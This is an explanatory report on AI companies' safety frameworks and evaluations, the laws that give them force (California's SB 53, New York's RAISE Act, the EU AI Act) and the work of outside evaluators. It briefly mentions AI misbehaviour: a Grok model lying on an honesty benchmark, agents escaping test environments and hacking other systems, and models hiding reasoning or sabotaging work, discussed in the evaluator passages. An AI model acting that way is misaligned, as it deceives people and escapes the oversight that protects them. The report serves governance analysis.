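### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

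The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations for the Deep Think update. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google said further safety evaluations had also cleared the update for release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, and that people therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it.

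The benchmark comparison is also less damning than it looks, because it compares a mode built for hard problems with the ordinary model, and some of the gain may come from the mode rather than the update. Abstract reasoning is not a dangerous ability in itself. But the framework refers to performance in general, and a jump of this size would be hard to call immaterial.

Google may have kept its promise to test the model if it did run additional evaluations, but outsiders could not check because Google published neither the tests nor the results at the time. Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but the Future of Life Institute still urges it to make its thresholds measurable.

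### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version that August, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. This version contained an unusually definite rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the honesty benchmark, xAI would not deploy it.

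One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. If xAI meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls "just below the threshold" only if it is a rate of lying.) This complied with the rule, though only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a second run with different questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

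This dispute is easier to judge than the others because xAI had named a test, a number and a consequence. Unfortunately, companies may learn from it that vague commitments are easier to defend, since OpenAI could call its own wording ambiguous while xAI had to argue that an explicit number did not count. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure at xAI that linked a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and concluded that the thresholds did not really bind the company.

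### Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others don't. It also added regular risk reports and a "roadmap" of public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

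Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for future models. The research organisation RAND had called the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

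The fullest account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy after pushing for it for about a year. He credits the old policy with getting many teams to work together on resisting jailbreaks, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next level required protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

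This prospect caused the "enormous amount of pressure" he felt to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He describes similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but does not think it led to unreasonable judgements. He was arguing for the policy change, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But his admission is more credible because an employee has little to gain by saying that the company's risk assessments were under pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also notes that the old policy's incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

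Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission also commits Anthropic to less. Under the old policy, readers could treat a result below the threshold as permission to continue and a result above it as a demand for action. Under the new policy, readers learn how Anthropic sees the risk but must look elsewhere to find out what it will do.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Readers who discussed *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were often blunter. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. A third argued that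 a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but says this was never the main aim. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and METR's proposal included an escape clause that let a company continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Instead of using such a clause, Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the higher thresholds, and Karnofsky says he does not believe today's models pose a high catastrophic risk. He also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, and thinks it would have taught other companies that they could drop inconvenient promises without consequences.

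Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop employees with sophisticated access to its systems. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic first had to meet it.

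### Whether a pause by one company only helps its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats Version 3.0's central argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, making the same point that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

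On this view, a pause makes the world safer only if it removes more danger from the company's own models than it adds by letting less careful rivals take the lead. Whether it does depends on how close the rivals are, how much worse their safeguards are, and whether the pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. Karnofsky thinks some companies are close behind and would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also expects governments to ignore one, because a company may be unable to show that a risk is low and also unable to convince others that it is high, a situation he calls the "grey zone". For example, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

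One difficulty is that every leading company can use this argument at once. Each may believe it is more careful than the others, and each makes money by continuing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Some of Karnofsky's readers also thought he treated public opinion as fixed. One argued that governments might become more willing to arrange a pause if the head of a leading company said loudly that it was possible and desirable.

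If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. The report must also explain how competitors' models and safeguards compare. This provides a partial check by involving people other than the executives, but they will still depend heavily on what Anthropic tells them.

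Some promises to delay also remain in version 3.4. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
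| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In July 2026, Anthropic also specified that steady progress would not count as crossing the "highly capable" threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It said the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This rules out one situation in which Anthropic might have had to delay. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

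Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a six-week delay of its latest frontier model anyway, to address security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue past January if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

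This is evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone. But six weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and investors might react differently to a longer pause. The delay was also voluntary, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have pointed to a written condition for resuming.

### What the scoring studies measure

Disputes over individual releases are a poor guide to how companies usually behave, because critics look hardest where they suspect a breach. Some researchers have therefore scored many companies against the same list of questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the promises companies first made in July 2023. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI rated the text of safety frameworks. The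 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of seven experts to grade companies' safety practices more broadly.

| Study | Method | Evidence | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no questions | Companies' own public documents, up to December 31, 2024 | 83% (OpenAI) to 13% (Apple), with a mean of 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | The frameworks' text, as of 2025 | 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere), with a median of 18% |
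| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Nine companies, 37 indicators | Mostly public material up to June 3, 2026, plus a survey | C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

In the White House study, a zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence from the company, not that they had found a broken promise. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, since details can help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Apple scored low, but it had signed a year after the first group and only months before the study's cut-off.

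Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, not their conduct. They took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were unsurprising. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Under this kind of rating, a company can get credit for a clear limit such as xAI's even if it ignores that limit. The ratings also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% doesn't apply to its current policy.

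The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to assessing conduct, but it relies more on opinion. The experts on its panel chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI, and that only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

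The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. This finding depends less on the panel members' views, because readers can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. Compliance with the remaining rules is harder to check. Establishing whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required would have meant examining the company's internal systems, which none of these studies did.

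## How laws and regulators use company evaluations

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union (EU) relies on companies' own tests in two parts of its AI Act. These laws give a company's wording legal weight, and Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing separate documents for regulators.

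### How a voluntary policy becomes a legal duty

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law grew out of a report by a group of experts, whom he had asked for recommendations after vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers reported too little to protect the public.

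SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Bad medical advice that harms many users one at a time would not count.

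The law turns documents that many companies already produced into duties:

| Document | What a large developer must do | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year | The public |
| System card | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, no later than the release | The public |
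| Assessment of risks from internal use | Send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Incident report | File it within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The authorities, in confidence |

California law requires a developer to write, implement and comply with its framework. Before 2026, a company that broke its own policy mainly risked criticism. Now the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. No one else can sue under the law, so customers and watchdog groups can only complain.

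The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the protection of model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it promises that outsiders will test every major model before release, skipping one test would break the law, and falsely claiming in a system card that the test took place would probably break it again. If it promises only to consider outside testing "where appropriate", it could skip the test with much less legal risk. The law therefore makes precise promises more believable, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making them.

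A company can also change its promises. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the new version can be less strict than the old one.

### False statements and outside evaluators

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still be illegal.

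This exception covers only statements. If OpenAI reasonably misread its legal obligations when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception might excuse what it told the public. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, although a court might accept a company's reading of an ambiguous rule. The ban on false statements extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so a misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a blog post or a voluntary policy could also violate it.

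The law requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its report on each new model to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators would satisfy the second requirement by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the provisions that legislators removed to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and moved assessments of internal use out of public view.

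*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these, because they can see what a system card leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. But legislators removed contractors from this protection.

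Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticises the law for expecting companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball defends the law and sees its lack of detailed standards as an advantage, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework without the state choosing any tests.

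### New York and the EU's Code of Practice

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that this version had higher penalties than California's SB 53 but lacked its whistleblower protections and transparency reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

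Neither state requires independent audits, but Illinois may start to. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, reported in May 2026 that the Illinois House had passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and described the bill as the first requirement for independent AI safety audits in US state law.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that even this duty does not require third-party evaluation.

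Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to more, and in return get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the Code's safety and security chapter with a policy for an imaginary developer. The developer defines tiers of risk, with at least one tier beyond its models' current abilities, and states which safeguards each tier requires. It reports to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. It then repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

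The Code also makes outside evaluation the default. In METR's example, evaluators receive the most capable version of the model, access to its reasoning, and a version with minimal safeguards. A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The Code also excuses a provider that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

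The first exception saves effort on minor models, but the provider makes the initial comparison and could get it wrong. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, for example, beat a supposedly more capable model on part of an RNA design test.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, since 2025 |
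| Outside evaluation | Company describes its approach and reports any use | No independent audit required | Expected, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

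Under California's law, the public can read a company's whole framework, apart from redactions. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that companies that sign the EU's Code must write frameworks and model reports but need not publish them in full. EU regulators, however, receive a detailed report on each model.

### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk", including screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. For most of these uses, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own product through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and data quality. It also confirms that the design process and the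 plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the product in an EU database. No outside body takes part, so this is self-certification in the everyday sense. It differs from SB 53 in that the EU wrote the requirements the product must meet, whereas a Californian developer largely writes its own.

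The EU has a stricter rule for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers can assess these systems themselves, a procedure called internal control, only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the system.

Internal control is still largely untested for AI. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When those duties apply, many providers will be assessing products built on another company's model. A firm that sells a recruitment tool can test how it ranks applicants, but the firm will depend on the model's developer for much of what it knows about the training data and the model's limits.

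### Separate documents for regulators

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practices that the law would formalise. Anthropic wrote that companies would now be "legally held to this standard". On December 19, it became the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with the law, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It had written a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

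Gallagher calls the new framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On this account, the document that legally binds Anthropic is vague, and its detailed promises have no legal force. Gallagher also thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant.

Anthropic had explained its choice before Gallagher made this criticism, writing that its voluntary policy should reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a reasonable case for a policy that can change quickly, but it does not explain why the binding document should omit safeguards that Anthropic already had in place and planned to keep.

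Although the binding document is thinner in other respects, it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, published two months later, dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all mention of cyber operations, according to GovAI.

It is also uncertain whether a company can decide which of its documents the law covers. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That description also fits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a court agreed, dropping the company's promise to pause would have been a material change to a legal framework, and Anthropic would have had to publish and justify the change within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, so the outcome might have been the same, but it would also have had a legal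 duty to follow the policy.

OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI designed it to meet "the baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

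The two OpenAI documents define the top level of cyber capability in almost the same words. The legal one also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory. Its section on safety safeguards is much less specific. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures suited to the model's capability, without listing what each level requires. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment", so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove a breach.

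Legal deadlines seem to have led companies across the industry to write longer frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated "fuller" ones as deadlines approached in the US and EU. It also found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. This is compatible with Gallagher's charge, because a company can write a long document for regulators and still leave its most demanding promises in a voluntary one.

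### Enforcement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, which gave California an early chance to use its new powers, but the attorney general would not confirm an investigation. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The summaries will be anonymous, so they may show how many problems the state hears about without revealing which companies had them.

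According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there are few outside checks on compliance, partly because most frameworks are new and little information is public. There are also no standardised external audits. A regulator that wants to enforce a framework therefore has few independent findings to use.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation.

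The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. The outcome could affect how companies evaluate and release models. Fining a company for an accident it disclosed could make it less willing to disclose the next one, but if regulators ignored such accidents, other people would bear the harm from its tests.

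### Who would test models under federal proposals

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Companies would still run their own evaluations, and government testers could look for dangers those evaluations had missed. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

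In practice, companies may have less choice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is effectively a licensing system. In early November, the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell which tests the government ran or what result would delay a model's release.

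Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give the government a formal role. None had become law by December 4, 2026. As Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to the companies:

| Proposal | Main difference |
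|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

The FRONTIER Act would leave companies most of their freedom to decide what counts as safe, although the government could overrule them in a dangerous case. Under the MONITOR Act, a company's test results would probably become evidence in an application, and an official would decide whether the results were good enough. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside companies could see how staff run the tests, which a system card rarely shows in full. But most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and leading developers now release several models in that time.

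Anthropic wants a federal law that would require developers to publish frameworks and system cards and make it illegal to lie about compliance. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By including SB 315, OpenAI appears to accept independent audits in principle.

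Federal action could also weaken the existing rules. Gallagher recounts that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end California's system without replacing it. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

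### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Governments outside the US and China also rely heavily on self-assessment. Schwab and colleagues studied 19 national jurisdictions and the EU, none of which, by their definition, hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Five researchers searched official sources between June 8 and July 30, 2026, using AI to help extract much of the text. They recorded a jurisdiction as having no rule on a subject only after completing a predefined search, and they asked outside experts to check the findings.

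They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread across 16 jurisdictions:

| Type of provision | Number |
|---|---|
| Records self-assessment | 90 |
| Allows an independent third party | 30 |
| Is part of a binding law | 6 |
| Is binding and requires the model's developer to test it | 2 |

Some provisions appear in more than one row because they allow either self-assessment or third-party assessment. The two in the last row are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law. The rest of the 136 are mostly guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed.

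Most provisions specify a type of test but not a passing result. Only two call for trials that measure how much a model adds to what people could already do, as Hong and colleagues did in biology. Provisions for independent checks tend to come from older rules in finance and data protection. Central bank guidance in the United Arab Emirates, for example, calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of financial firms' AI suppliers every year.

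Many governments are building the capacity to test models themselves. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can enforce its conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

The figure of 90 out of 136 describes how governments write rules, not necessarily how much testing companies do. The count gives equal weight to a sentence in a national strategy and to Article 55. New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. Schwab and colleagues also left out defence and national security, where governments may do more of their own testing but publish less about it.

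### How public officials use vendors' reports

Governments also read companies' reports when they buy AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies the FactSheet, a form that American cities, counties and states use to question AI vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies separate from the research centre GovAI, created the form. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use.

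The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3 for how much useful information they contained. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer without a description of the test.

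The interviews help explain these gaps. Many officials wanted to use the form to judge whether a product was good enough for their agency. Vendors often saw it as a chance to advertise, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. Some officials shared the vendors' priorities, and one cared about whether a product solved the problem rather than how it worked.

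Even a detailed answer may not help an official who lacks the expertise to interpret it. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a vendor has completed the form, leaving each agency to judge the quality of the answers. Similarly, a system card can contain every summary California requires and still give readers little basis for judging the tests.

The study is small, and most of the vendors interviewed had fewer than 50 employees, so its figures do not show how OpenAI or Anthropic would fill in the same form. The vendors also answered voluntarily, without a law like California's against misleading statements. The researchers had volunteered with the coalition, which helped them understand how agencies use the form but may have made them more sympathetic to it.

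Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. When a vendor writes that people review its system's decisions for bias, an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. Agencies often use certificates from outside auditors, such as those for information security, to check a vendor's general practices. Officials had no comparable certificate for bias or for how a model behaves.

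## What outside evaluators add to company reports

An outside evaluator can check a company's account of its tests, run tests the company did not think of, and publicly disagree with its conclusions. Most outside evaluators used to work remotely, in the weeks before a launch. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit some of them to their offices, on quite different terms.

### What makes an evaluator independent

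According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise in testing advanced models, should hold no equity in the company it evaluates, and should not depend on that company financially or operationally.

The terms of each assignment matter as much as the evaluator's general position. Either side may choose the questions. The company decides how much the evaluator can see, and it may pay for the evaluation. It may also keep the right to edit or block the report, and it may be free to ignore the findings.

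An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in another. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models from 2025 that METR did without the developers' involvement. The developers could not edit those reports, but METR could not see their internal records. A company that opens its training records to an evaluator reveals far more and will usually want a say in what the evaluator publishes.

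If a company can block publication of an outside evaluation, it can keep unfavourable verdicts from the public. Suppose an evaluator reaches a favourable verdict on 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. A favourable verdict then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 2.25, even if the company would have blocked an unfavourable one. Each blocked verdict would have divided those odds by 6. The power to block publication can also make favourable verdicts weaker evidence if evaluators soften their criticism to get their work published.

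### Short tests before release

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to examine dangers such as deception, cyberattacks and help with laboratory work. METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since March 2023 and accepts no payment for this. Because it works with several companies, its results are easier to compare than the companies' own.

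These tests usually examined the finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about those by questioning the model. Evaluation awareness also makes the test results less reliable. Apollo thinks final tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the argument, since it announced seven weeks later that it would work inside OpenAI, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

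METR tried a broader approach with four companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to launch a model. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information METR could include in the public report.

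### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also review the company's argument instead of testing the model. METR first did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic provided, including the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR's questions included whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would rest on, but could not publish the answers.

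METR graded each of Anthropic's claims on its reasoning, the completeness of the information, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It had more doubts about the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because a model might pursue simple bad aims without writing them down.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic addressed some of the issues and METR raised some new ones. Someone who read only the finished risk report would not have known how much METR had contributed.

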